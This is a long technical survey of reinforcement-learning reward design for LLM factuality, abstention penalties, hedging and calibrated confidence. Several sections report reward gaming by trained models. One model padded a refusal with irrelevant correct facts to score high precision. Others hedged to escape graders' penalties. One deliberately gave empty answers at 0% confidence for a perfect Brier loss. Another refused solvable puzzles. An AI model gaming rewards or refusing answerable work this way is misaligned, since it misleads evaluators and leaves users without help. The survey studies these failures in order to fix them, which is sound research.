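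Rewarding coverage can also push a model to guess if the checklist contains facts it hasn't learned. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead draws the checklist from the model's own knowledge. The researchers sampled eight answers per question from the model before training, checked every claim against Wikipedia and kept the important ones that were supported. During training, the model earned credit for each of these facts it included and lost credit for contradicting or omitting them. A separate scoring model judged whether the answer's other claims were likely to be true.

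In Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, rewards based on factual precision (the share of claims that are supported) consistently reduced the number of relevant facts the models included, while rewards based on a checklist of facts gave the best balance of precision and coverage. The checklist can include only facts that the untrained model produced in at least one of its samples, so it doesn't reward learning anything new.

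### Padding with safe claims

If a developer rewards detail without checking relevance, the model can write more without answering more of the question. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov et al., 2026) describes an early experiment in which someone asked a model who Leon Wildes was. The model replied that he was an immigration attorney, added that details of his work weren't readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

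They trained Llama 3.1 8B with a reward that has up to three parts. For F supported claims out of a total of T, the first part is F/(T + 1), the smoothed precision from the earlier table. The second part pays for detail and is proportional to log(1 + F). The third gives a bonus if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model. The researchers tested different combinations on six sets of questions, with GPT-4o comparing the answers for overall quality:

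| Parts of the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

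With the combination of precision and detail, the model made 15 more supported claims and 12 fewer unsupported claims per answer than the original. However, GPT-4o preferred its answers only 37% of the time, and the researchers found that the model had added general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. Adding the relevance bonus to precision solved most of this problem, although a high weight on detail brought it back.

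Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also warn that rewarding precision alone shortens answers, but in this comparison the number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0. This is likely because the extra one in the denominator means that each additional supported claim raises the reward. Before the reinforcement learning, the model had learned to imitate the most precise of ten sampled answers to each question, and that stage shortened its answers to an average of 17.5 supported claims. Selecting answers for precision can therefore cause omission even without a penalty.

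Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, independently tried to reproduce five training methods, including this one. They found the same weakness in the reward but not the same benefits. Precision on biographies rose by only about one percentage point, compared with 21 in the original results, and the number of supported claims fell. The team trained for about a tenth as many steps and adjusted only a small set of added weights, so the result doesn't refute the original claims.

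Their examples show that the reward can be high even when an answer fails to address the question. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it wasn't sure it had any information about him, then described what garden designers do and named some famous ones. This answer scored 0.93 out of a possible 1 for precision. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84. A reply that said only "I don't know who this is" would contain no claims and score 0, so the reward strongly favored a padded refusal over a plain one.

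These examples came from a run that left out the relevance bonus. When Amatya and colleagues restored it, the reward still rose with the number of supported but irrelevant claims, which they call filler. The bonus can add at most 0.1 points, so it can't outweigh a large gain in precision.

Their results don't show that training made filler more common, since it appeared in about two fifths of the biographies from every method that gave long answers. When they stopped counting irrelevant claims as supported, precision on biographies fell by about 7 points for the original model and 4 for the trained one. On a second set of questions, it fell by 13 points for the original model and 15 for the trained one. The automatic labels also overstated how many claims were irrelevant. Where two human annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed only 55% of the "irrelevant" labels.

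Precision can also make an almost empty answer look good. Another of the five methods, which learned from short question-and-answer examples, cut the average biography from 274 words to 3. Its biographies had the highest precision, at 37%, but contained only 0.4 supported claims on average.

### How graders score a hedged answer

Graders can ignore a hedge and judge only the claim it qualifies. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) did this when grading short factual answers in *Wrong with Confidence*. If a reply committed to one or more candidate answers, the raters marked its content correct or incorrect, whatever doubt the model expressed. "Possibly 1930" then scores the same as "1930", so a model can't protect its score by hedging, but it also has no incentive to warn the reader when it is unsure.

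A grader that is more lenient with hedged errors than with plain ones creates an incentive to hedge every answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point whether or not it is hedged, a plain wrong answer loses L = 3 points, and a hedged wrong answer loses only 1. Hedging then has a higher expected score at every level of confidence below 100%. The confidence threshold for answering also falls from 0.75 to 0.5, so the model gives more wrong answers. If a hedged wrong answer earns partial credit, for example 0.2 points, then even a hedged blind guess scores higher than declining.

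A developer can prevent this by also reducing the reward for hedged answers that are correct:

| Form of reply | If correct | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 1 | −3 |
| Hedged answer | 0.8 | −1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

Under this table, the model scores best by declining when its confidence is below about 0.56, hedging between 0.56 and 0.91, and answering plainly above that. If the model is well calibrated, readers can now infer from a hedge that the claim has roughly a 56% to 91% chance of being correct. Wang and colleagues suggest a similar scheme at the end of their 2025 study but haven't tested it. Their scheme uses a firm tone for high confidence, a tentative tone for moderate confidence and a refusal for low confidence. Reporting confidence as a number would allow finer distinctions.

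Language-model judges make it harder to predict how a hedge will score. In the same study, the judge could label a sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not in need of factual support. The instructions listed opinions and disclaimers as examples of the last category, which never counts against an answer, so a model can add "I can't be certain of every date" without being penalized. If the judge also treated "the bridge may have opened in 1930" as a disclaimer, the model would avoid the penalty for a wrong date. The instructions to be "extremely strict" and to mark doubtful sentences as unsupported should make this less likely.

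How certain an answer sounds can also affect a judge's verdict. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five language models as judges of paired answers, some of which contained words that expressed certainty or doubt. These words changed the verdicts of all five judges. When judging how well answers followed instructions, the judges chose the better answer more often if words of certainty were added to the worse one. More capable judges were less affected, so the problem may be smaller with current models.

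### Do hedges mark errors?

Models' hedges are a weak indication of which answers are wrong, even when no penalty is stated. Sadi and colleagues asked five open models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with a key detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models were instructed to answer accurately and concisely, but not asked to express confidence.

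The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones, so hedges carried some information. A hedged answer was wrong 64% of the time and an unhedged one 40% of the time. But most answers, wrong or correct, carried no hedge and sounded equally sure. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the wording scored 0.56 at separating wrong answers from correct ones.

At a penalty of 1, the reported rates imply an average score of about 0.11 points per attempted question. A program could use the hedges to raise the average to about 0.16 by withholding every hedged answer. At a penalty of 3, even the unhedged answers would lose points on average.

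Removing the key detail from questions made the models wrong more often, but they hedged their wrong answers at about the same rate (27.3%, compared with 22.3% for complete questions), and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The two raters agreed only moderately at first on what counted as a hedge, but they agreed completely after rereading the definitions and scoring the wording again.

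The request for concise answers may have discouraged hedging. *MRI-Eval* (2026) found an even weaker signal in 5,460 answers from four models to questions about magnetic resonance imaging. Hedging didn't predict errors at all, with a score of about 0.50 for every model. Both studies tested finished models on questions with definite answers and didn't vary the penalty for errors, so they can't show whether training with such a penalty would make hedges more or less informative.

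### Do penalties make models hedge more?

Models have a clear incentive to hedge when a grader treats hedged errors leniently, but there is little direct evidence that penalties increase verbal hedging. The long-answer experiments measured claims, coverage and refusals, not how often the models wrote "possibly" or "may". Some replies, such as the one about Diego Suarez, do express doubt, but in that case the model was honest about not knowing him and earned its points through padding. A direct test would train copies of one model with different penalties and count the hedges on true and false claims separately.

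Some developers already expect the problem. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, includes a safeguard against captions that hedge systematically to get a better verdict from the judge. The number of uncertain phrases a caption may contain depends on its length. Each phrase beyond this quota multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so two extra phrases reduce it by 18% and five by 39%. The researchers chose this factor without tuning it.

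The safeguard counts hedges without checking whether they are justified, so a caption could lose reward for expressing appropriate doubt about a blurry image. If scores can be negative, an extra hedge would also reduce the penalty for a wrong answer, since multiplying −3 by 0.905 gives about −2.7.

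## How large to make the penalty

Most of the penalties in experiments so far were convenient numbers. *TruthRL* used 1, for example, and Che and colleagues used 4.5 to study collapse. A developer who wants a useful assistant needs a reason to prefer one value to another. They can base the choice on the harm that errors do, on the model's accuracy, or on the results of training with several values. Some methods adjust the rewards during training instead of using a fixed value.

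### From the cost of an error

A developer can set the penalty by dividing the harm of a wrong answer by the benefit of a right one, measuring both against what happens if the assistant declines. When it does decline, the user usually finds the answer some other way, so the benefit of a right answer is often just the time saved.

In one invented case, a quiz player asks when a bridge opened, and would otherwise spend two minutes looking it up. The player would give up one minute to avoid the embarrassment of a wrong year. In a second invented case, a nurse asks for the dose of a drug, and would otherwise spend two minutes checking the hospital's reference book. Colleagues catch 19 in 20 wrong doses. The other one reaches a patient and does harm that the hospital counts as 4,000 minutes of staff time, so the average harm of a wrong dose is 200 minutes.

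| | Trivia answer | Medical dose |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of a right answer | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Harm of a wrong answer | 1 minute | 200 minutes |
| L | 0.5 | 100 |
| Threshold | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Average result of answering with a 40% chance of being right | gains 0.2 minutes | loses 119 minutes |
| Average result of answering with a 90% chance of being right | gains 1.7 minutes | loses 18 minutes |

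A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 0.5, which is wrong for both users. The assistant would refuse to guess the bridge's opening year at 40% confidence, even though the quiz player would gain from the guess. It would give the nurse a dose at 90% confidence, even though each such answer loses the hospital 18 minutes on average.

The right penalty also depends on the situation. If the nurse has no reference book and a right answer is worth 50 minutes, the same dose question has a penalty of 4 and a threshold of 0.8.

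Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, suggest a penalty of 100 for medical diagnosis and 1 for help with homework, but don't derive either number from harms and benefits. The main objection to deriving a penalty that way is that nobody knows the harms precisely. If colleagues miss one wrong dose in 100 instead of one in 20, the penalty falls to 20. If they miss one in ten, it rises to 200. Between penalties of 20 and 200, the threshold rises only from 0.95 to 0.995, but the risk of error the assistant may take on an answer falls from about 1 in 21 to 1 in 201.

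A penalty can also match the harm and still be useless for training, because the model may have no answers that are good enough. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on questions from MedMCQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams:

| Training penalty | Threshold | Questions answered | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 50.1% |
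| 1 | 0.5 | 53.8% | 59.3% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 21.1% | 75.5% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 7.3% | 87.0% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.4% | not reported |

The model trained with a penalty of 10 declined almost everything, but it still had the best score of the five under that penalty. The one trained at 5 would have lost about three points per 100 questions. A hospital that needs a threshold of 0.99 should conclude that this model isn't fit to give doses, and training it with a penalty of 100 would only confirm that.

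### From the model's ability

A developer can instead make the model answer every training question, measure its average accuracy, p, and keep the penalty below the break-even value of p/(1 − p). Answering everything then earns points on average, which removes one of the conditions for the collapse that Che and colleagues analyse.

The further the penalty is above break-even, the greater the risk that the model declines too much. In Bottman and Oblomkov's mathematics runs, the model kept answering when the penalty was slightly above break-even but stopped when it was four times break-even. Mohamadi and colleagues found a similar pattern on logic puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. Without a penalty, their model learned to solve about 84% of the puzzles, which puts the break-even penalty at about 5. With a penalty of 10, the model was declining 97%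 of the easier puzzles by step 80 of training but only 10% by step 300, which they call a "transient crisis". With a penalty of 20, it ended up declining everything.

A penalty above the break-even point doesn't always make a model decline every question. The medical model got 48% of questions right before penalty training began, so its break-even penalty was about 0.92. Under higher penalties of 1, 2 and 5, the model still answered some questions, and its accuracy on them was above the threshold each time.

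The more serious objection is that the break-even penalty doesn't depend on how much harm a wrong answer does. A penalty of p/(1 − p), where p is the model's average accuracy, sets the confidence threshold for answering at p. A model that is right 30% of the time would get a penalty of 0.43 and learn to answer whenever it is more than 30% sure. A model that is right 90% of the time would get a penalty of 9 and have to be 90% sure. The weaker model would therefore have more freedom to guess, even if both were advising the same nurse on doses.

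Break-even is more useful as a limit on the penalty in the first stage of training. As accuracy improves, the developer could raise the penalty towards the cost-based value, but nobody has yet tested this version of the schedule.

### By trying several values

The most direct method is to train with several penalties and keep the model with the best results. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two models on MedMCQA with an added "I don't know" option. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, while the reward for declining, r, varied. The threshold is then (1 + r)/2, and Mohamadi and colleagues convert the reward to a penalty with the formula L = (1 + r)/(1 − r). The results for Granite-3.3-2B, with about 2 billion parameters, and Qwen3-4B, with about 4 billion, were these:

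| Reward for declining | L | Granite: correct | Wrong | Declined | Qwen: correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.6 | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 1 | 15% | 6% | 78% | 55.7% | 27% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 1.86 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41% |

Neither model declined at a reward of −0.5, as the threshold of 0.25 predicts for questions with four options. At higher rewards, Qwen's abstention rose gradually, while Granite went from declining 7% of the questions to declining 78% in one step, and then stopped answering.

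Jha and colleagues think larger models are better calibrated and so cope better with rewards for declining. A simpler explanation is that the two models have different break-even penalties. Before training, and without the option to decline, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right and Qwen got 67.5%, so they would break even at penalties of about 0.88 and 2.08. Granite's abstention jumped between penalties of 0.6 and 1, on either side of its break-even point. Qwen was never trained with a penalty above its break-even point, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from the effect of accuracy. Training Qwen with a penalty of 4 would help separate them.

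The Granite model trained at the highest reward answered no questions, probably because its training failed. Under that reward's penalty of 1.86, the Granite model trained at a reward of 0 would have earned about four points per 100 questions, compared with 0 for the model that answered none. But the test set had only about 100 questions, and the difference would disappear if the model trained at a reward of 0 had made nine errors instead of six. With so few questions, any difference of a few percentage points in the table is also unreliable.

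On MATH, a set of competition problems without answer options, Granite almost never answered "I don't know" before training, and reinforcement learning alone didn't change that. Jha and colleagues therefore first trained it to imitate examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5 for declining, it got 35% right and 26% wrong and declined 39%. They count this as a success because the original model got 46% right and 54% wrong, but reinforcement learning without the imitation stage had produced 66% right and 34% wrong. Compared with that model, the one that declined gave 31 fewer correct answers and eight fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, which is worthwhile only if the penalty for an error is above about 3.9.

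After a sweep like this, the developer still needs a way to choose between the settings. Jha and colleagues report, among other measures, the number of refusals divided by refusals plus wrong answers, which gives a perfect score to the Granite model that declined every question. On plain accuracy, the best setting is the one that never declines. Any score between these extremes assumes something about how bad an error is, so the developer has to estimate that to pick the best setting, even if the sweep let them avoid it when setting the penalty. The chosen value also may not suit another model, since a reward of 0 left Qwen answering 84% of the questions and Granite only about a fifth.

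### By checking whether any answer in the group is right

In *KARL*, researchers at Tsinghua University base the reward for declining on whether the model currently seems able to answer the question. The model gives eight replies to each question. Correct replies get 1 and wrong answers get −1. The reward for declining is −1 if at least one of the eight replies is correct, and 1 if none is.

The researchers designed this after seeing models collapse under fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on NaturalQuestions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, with 64, 128 or 256 questions in each training batch. Abstention rose and accuracy fell early in training at every batch size, and with batches of 64 the model soon declined every question. The researchers trace this "abstention trap" to groups that contain only wrong answers and refusals. These were the most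 common of the groups that affect how often a model declines, and GRPO encourages the refusals in them however slightly the reward for refusing exceeds the reward for a wrong answer.

To avoid the trap, they divided training into two stages. In the first, half the questions used a simple reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so groups without a correct answer had no effect. The other half used the switching reward, as did every question in the second stage. When all the first-stage questions used the simple reward, the model stopped declining altogether, and it didn't start again in the second stage because it produced no refusals to reward. When none of them used it, the final model got 36.0% of the test questions right, compared with 42.7% for the even mixture.

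The switching reward has no stated penalty, but it does imply a confidence threshold. Suppose the other seven replies in a group are all attempts, each with a chance p of being right. A refusal earns 1 if all seven are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)⁷, and −1 otherwise. Another attempt earns 1 with probability p and −1 otherwise. Attempting an answer therefore pays when

p > (1 − p)⁷,

which is true when p is above about 0.20. That is the threshold set by a penalty of about 0.26, and GRPO's division by the spread of rewards raises it only to about 0.22. If the other seven replies are all refusals, a lone attempt has as large an advantage when it is right as it has a disadvantage when it is wrong, so the threshold is 0.5 and the equivalent penalty is 1.

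Neither threshold is based on harm. If the nurse's assistant has a 30% chance of getting a dose right, at least one of eight attempts will be correct 94% of the time, and the reward will then penalize refusals as heavily as wrong doses. The threshold depends on the group size, which developers usually choose based on how much computing it requires. By the same calculation, before GRPO's rescaling, the threshold is about 0.32 for groups of four and 0.13 for groups of 16. In the experiments, a model trained with groups of four did decline more often, on 57% of questions compared with 41% for groups of eight. Groups of 16 made no further difference, at 42%.

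The researchers tested two models on four sets of questions, and their method got a higher reliability score than the fixed reward in seven of the eight comparisons. But that score gives 0 to a model that declines everything and equals accuracy for a model that answers everything, so declining every question can never score higher than guessing on every question. If errors are penalized, which method is better depends on the size of the penalty. BioASQ, in the second row below, is a set of biomedical questions that the researchers used only for testing.

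| Model and test | *KARL*: correct | Wrong | Fixed reward: correct | Wrong | *KARL* scores higher if L is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, NaturalQuestions | 42.7% | 16.7% | 34.9% | 11.5% | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BioASQ | 57.7% | 9.5% | 39.0% | 4.0% | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NaturalQuestions | 26.3% | 24.2% | 11.9% | 5.1% | 0.75 |

The switching reward preserves more correct answers than the fixed reward, so it suits the quiz player. For medical questions with a penalty near 100, the model trained with the fixed reward would do better, and declining every question would do better than using either model.

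The training questions also have to include some that the model can't answer. After training only on questions it already got right about 90% of the time, Llama declined 0.5% of the test questions and got 51% wrong. The same could happen to a developer who picks easy questions to keep a fixed penalty below break-even, although nobody tested this.

### By adjusting for each question and each batch

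*To Answer or to Abstain*, from City University of Hong Kong and Alibaba, applies a finer adjustment to an assistant that searches Wikipedia. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Before training with the option to decline, the researchers measure how often a version of the assistant that always answers gets each question right. If that rate is p, declining earns

1 − p^γ,

minus a correction for the batch. The exponent γ, which they call the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. A smaller γ lowers the reward for declining. (They treat any p below 0.05 as 0.05.)

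The batch correction compares the share of replies that were refusals with the share the formula predicts, which is the average of 1 − p^γ. Suppose the prediction is 30% and declining a question earns 0.4. If the assistant declines 65% of the time, halfway from 30% to 100%, the reward moves halfway from 0.4 to −1, which is −0.3. If it declines 15% of the time, halfway from 30% to 0%, the reward moves halfway from 0.4 to 1, which is 0.7. Smoothing over several batches keeps the reward from fluctuating sharply.

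On this scale the threshold equals the reward for declining. In the example it is 0.4 before the correction, 0.7 if the assistant declines too rarely, and 0 if it declines too often, because even a guess that is almost certainly wrong then scores better than declining. The threshold for one question therefore depends on how often the assistant declines the others.

Without the correction, answering pays when p is above 1 − p^γ. Solving this for each γ gives the cutoffs in the next table, along with the results for an assistant that had first learned to imitate 5,000 successful searches:

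| γ | Answering pays if p is above | Equivalent L | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 48.4% | 21.0% | 30.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |
| 0.125 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 54.5% | 33.0% | 12.5% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |

The courage factor therefore works much like a penalty between 0 and 1, and no allowed value makes the assistant more cautious than a penalty of 1 would. The researchers prefer γ = 0.2, which gives the best balance between accuracy over all questions and accuracy on those the assistant answers.

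One objection to such a reward is that it depends on the assistant's usual accuracy instead of the harm an error would do. With γ = 1, declining earns 0.1 on a question the assistant usually gets right 90% of the time and 0.8 on one it gets right 20% of the time. Suppose unusual search results leave the assistant with a 50% chance of being right on each. The reward favours answering the first and declining the second, although the confidence is the same and an error might do the same harm. If the first question is about a dose, the assistant learns to guess when a normally reliable search has failed. The estimates of usual accuracy, p, also predate this stage of training, so the assistant has a reason to keep declining questions it has since learned to answer.

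The researchers also warn that the adjusted reward could lead the assistant to decline more questions about minority cultures or less common languages, because language models tend to do worse on these topics. A fixed penalty would have some of the same effect, since the assistant is less likely to be right about them. But the adjusted reward also requires more confidence on these topics than on familiar ones.

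The adjustment does help keep the assistant from declining nearly every question. When the researchers skipped the imitation stage and gave a fixed reward of 0.05 for declining, the assistant declined 99.9% of the questions. With the adjusted reward and γ = 0.2, it declined 24.6% and got 45.9% right. GRPO's rescaling makes even such a small reward push the assistant strongly towards declining, but the batch correction can counter this by turning the reward negative.

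After the imitation stage, fixed rewards no longer caused a collapse, and adjusting them had only a small advantage. At a penalty of 0.5, the best adjusted setting would score about 39 points per 100 questions and the best fixed one about 37. At a penalty of 1, both would score about 30. At a penalty of 3, the assistant trained with a fixed reward of 0.8 would score about 3, while every adjusted setting would score below zero.

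### By training for many penalties

A developer whose users face different costs could train a separate model for each penalty, or a single model that reads the penalty in its instructions. Mohamadi and colleagues tried both with Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH. They trained five separate models and scored each one under all five penalties. The scores are averages per problem, and the best in each column is in bold:

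| Training penalty | Scored at L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 5 | L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.890** | 0.781 | 0.671 | 0.344 | −0.202 |
| 1 | 0.883 | **0.818** | **0.753** | 0.558 | 0.233 |
| 2 | 0.868 | 0.809 | 0.749 | **0.571** | 0.273 |
| 5 | 0.841 | 0.785 | 0.729 | 0.561 | 0.282 |
| 10 | 0.640 | 0.615 | 0.591 | 0.516 | **0.392** |

These results suggest that a developer who knows the harm of an error only to within a factor of two or three would lose little if the true penalty is between 2 and 5. When it is 2, the models trained at penalties of 1, 2 and 5 all score within 0.03 of one another, and when it is 5, they score within 0.02. Larger misjudgments lower the score more. Using the model trained at 1 when the true penalty is 10 loses 0.16 points per problem, and using the model trained at 10 when errors carry no penalty loses 0.25. The researchers chose when to stop each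 run by its score on these same problems, so the scores may be slightly too high.

The cautious model's refusals were right on average for its own penalty of 10, but would have been too frequent at a penalty of 1. It usually declined 878 of the 2,538 test problems. The model trained without a penalty got 75% of its answers to those problems right, which is below the 91% needed to justify answering at a penalty of 10. At a penalty of 1, answering with that accuracy would have gained about half a point per problem.

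Some refusals were excessive even at the intended penalty. On one logic puzzle, the model trained without a penalty was right on every attempt. The model trained with a penalty of 10 declined the same puzzle 72% of the time, although it never answered incorrectly. It often reasoned most of the way to the solution and then gave up, citing the time taken or the puzzle's complexity.

For the single model, the researchers picked one of the same five penalties at random for each problem and stated it in the prompt. The model declined more as the stated penalty rose, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separate models. A model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five values, scored slightly better.

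If a model ignores the stated penalty, its average reward is the share of correct answers minus 3.6 times the share of wrong ones, exactly as if the penalty were always 3.6. The model can therefore improve a great deal by learning a single level of caution, and it gains from using the stated penalty only afterwards. This is why training can leave a model with only a weak response to the stated penalty. Moon's model, trained on examples with four stated thresholds, responded more strongly, but a small change of wording undid its caution.

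Simply telling existing models about a penalty worked even less well. Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,273 questions from American medical licensing exams, with penalties of up to 100. None of the models declined any questions. But on the harder GPQA science questions, GPT-4o declined 5% without a penalty and 21% at a penalty of 100.

Separate models can also work in sequence, starting with the most cautious and passing each problem to the next most cautious if a model declines. On MATH, the full sequence, with training penalties from 10 down to 0, got 90.0% right and 10.0% wrong, using an average of 1.58 attempts per problem. This loses the protection of the cautious models, because the last model answers almost anything. At a penalty of 10, the sequence would score about −0.10 per problem, while the most cautious model alone scores 0.39. Stopping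 at the model trained with a penalty of 1 gave 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, hardly different from using that model alone. A developer therefore has to choose the last model based on how harmful an error would be.

| Method | What the developer needs to know | What it controls | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of error | The harm and benefit of answering, compared with declining | How sure the model must be before it answers | Estimates are rough, uses differ, and a weak model may have nothing good enough to say |
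| Break-even penalty | Accuracy when the model answers every training question | The risk of collapse during training | Lets weaker models guess more, whatever the harm |
| Trying several values | A score for comparing the results | The mix of correct, wrong and declined answers | The score contains its own assumption about cost, and the best value may not suit another model |
| *KARL* | Whether any answer in the group is correct | Declining on questions the model never gets right | Sets a low threshold that depends on group size and ignores harm |
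| *To Answer or to Abstain* | The past success rate on each question and the share of refusals in each batch | The overall refusal rate | Encourages guessing when a search fails on a usually easy question |
| One model per penalty | The penalty for each use | A separate level of caution for each use | Needs a training run for each penalty, and large penalties can silence the model |
| One model told the penalty | The range of penalties in training and the right one for each request | Caution that can change with each request | The model learns one average level of caution and responds weakly to the number |

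## Training stated confidence and declining afterwards

A developer can also keep the penalty out of training. The assistant then answers every question and reports how likely its answer is to be right. A program shows the user the answer if that probability meets a threshold and "I don't know" otherwise. Moon's external program worked this way, using confidence scores from existing models. Other groups have trained models to report better scores.

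Suppose the assistant answers "1932" and reports 80% confidence. At a penalty of 1, the threshold is 0.5, so the program shows the answer. At a penalty of 9, the threshold is 0.9, so the program withholds the answer. The penalty is a single number in the program, so the same model can serve both the quiz player and the nurse.

### Scores that reward an honest probability

This works only if honest reports earn the best average reward in training. Suppose the assistant has a 70% chance of being right, and it loses points equal to the gap between its report and the outcome, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Reporting 70% loses 0.42 points on average, while reporting 100% loses only 0.30, so this score rewards exaggeration. Under a proper scoring rule, no report has a better average score than the assistant's true belief. The rule is strictly proper if every other report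 does worse.

The Brier score, the best-known example, squares the difference. Let c be the reported confidence, and let Y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The assistant loses (c − Y)². If its true chance of being right is p, its average loss is

(c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first part is zero only when c equals p, and the second part doesn't depend on the reported confidence. In the example, reporting 70% loses 0.21, reporting 90% loses 0.25 and reporting 100% loses 0.30.

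### From many thresholds to one score

The Brier score is closely related to the threshold rule. The program shows an answer when c is above t. On the scale that Terven and colleagues use, a shown answer scores Y − t and declining scores 0.

Suppose the developer doesn't know which threshold users will need, and averages the score over all values of t from 0 to 1. Thresholds above c contribute nothing, because the program declines. The others contribute

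∫₀ᶜ (Y − t) dt = cY − c²/2 = ½[Y − (c − Y)²].

The last step holds because Y is either 0 or 1, so Y² = Y. The average threshold score is therefore (Y − Brier loss)/2. Since Y doesn't depend on the report, the report with the lowest expected Brier loss also has the highest expected score averaged across all thresholds.

An exaggerated report loses points only at thresholds between the true chance of being right and the reported chance. If the assistant has a 70% chance of being right but reports 90%, the program makes the wrong choice only for thresholds between 70% and 90%. The average loss over all thresholds is 0.02, half of the 0.04 that the exaggeration adds to the Brier loss.

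Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same link, but first rescale the rewards to lie between −1 and 1. Without rescaling, the penalty t/(1 − t) grows without limit as t approaches 1. Averaging this penalty over t gives a wrong answer a reward of c + ln(1 − c). This is still part of a proper scoring rule, but it falls to minus infinity when the assistant reports 100% confidence.

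### Why the Brier score needs a reward for being right

An assistant can get a perfect Brier score by being wrong on purpose. If it claims that the bridge opened in 1066 and reports 0% confidence, its penalty is zero. A genuine attempt with a 30% chance of being right receives an average penalty of 0.21, even if the assistant honestly reports 30% confidence.

Che and colleagues calculate how the expected Brier score changes as a model's chance of being right, p, increases. When the model reports its confidence honestly, the slope is 2p − 1, which is negative whenever p is below one half. Training on the Brier score alone therefore pushes a model to get worse at the questions it finds hard.

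In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) observed this in practice. Their starting model answered 63.0% of questions correctly on HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from more than one document. After they trained it on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to 0%. It gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, and its Brier loss was also 0.

The remedy is to add a reward of w points for a correct answer, which changes the slope to w − 1 + 2p. The next table compares an honest attempt with a deliberate failure, which earns 0 at every value of w:

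| Chance of being right | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 1.71 |

Damani and colleagues use w = 1 and prove that the model then earns the highest expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly. Che and colleagues agree that this is the best policy, but recommend a weight above 1. They point out that at w = 1 the slope is only 2p, so training barely pushes the model towards accuracy on questions it nearly always gets wrong. At p = 0.02, the slope is 0.04 with w = 1 and 1.04 with w = 2.

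Some proper scoring rules can't be repaired this way. The logarithmic score's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the assistant gave to the actual outcome, so it has no upper limit. With w = 1, an honest attempt at p = 0.3 scores −0.31 on average, still less than a deliberate failure. Damani and colleagues tested this with a game in which the model could either predict the next draw from five options or give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. The model trained with the logarithmic score gave the invalid answer almost every time, while the one trained with the Brier score predicted 34.4% of draws correctly. But on HotpotQA, training with the logarithmic score reached 59.5% accuracy, close to the 62.1% for the Brier version, so the risk of deliberate failure depends on the questions.

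### A repair for the slide into silence

Che and colleagues propose this combined reward to fix the collapse they found in models trained to decline, where the reward and the KL term both had less effect on training as answers became rare. The slope of the Brier reward with respect to the reported confidence c is 2(p − c), where p is the model's chance of being right, and it doesn't shrink in the same way. If a model has a 90% chance of being right but reports 1%, the slope is 1.78, which favors a higher report.

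The reward has to distinguish between confidence levels across the whole range, even if the developer needs only one threshold and the program hides every answer below it. When Che and colleagues simulated a reward that ignored differences below the threshold, the reported confidence moved to the threshold, and the results were never better than with the full score.

With a penalty of 4.5, their simulated model had declined every question, even when it had a strong signal of which ones were easy. A simulated model trained to report its confidence answered 44.2% of the same questions and earned 97% of the best possible score.

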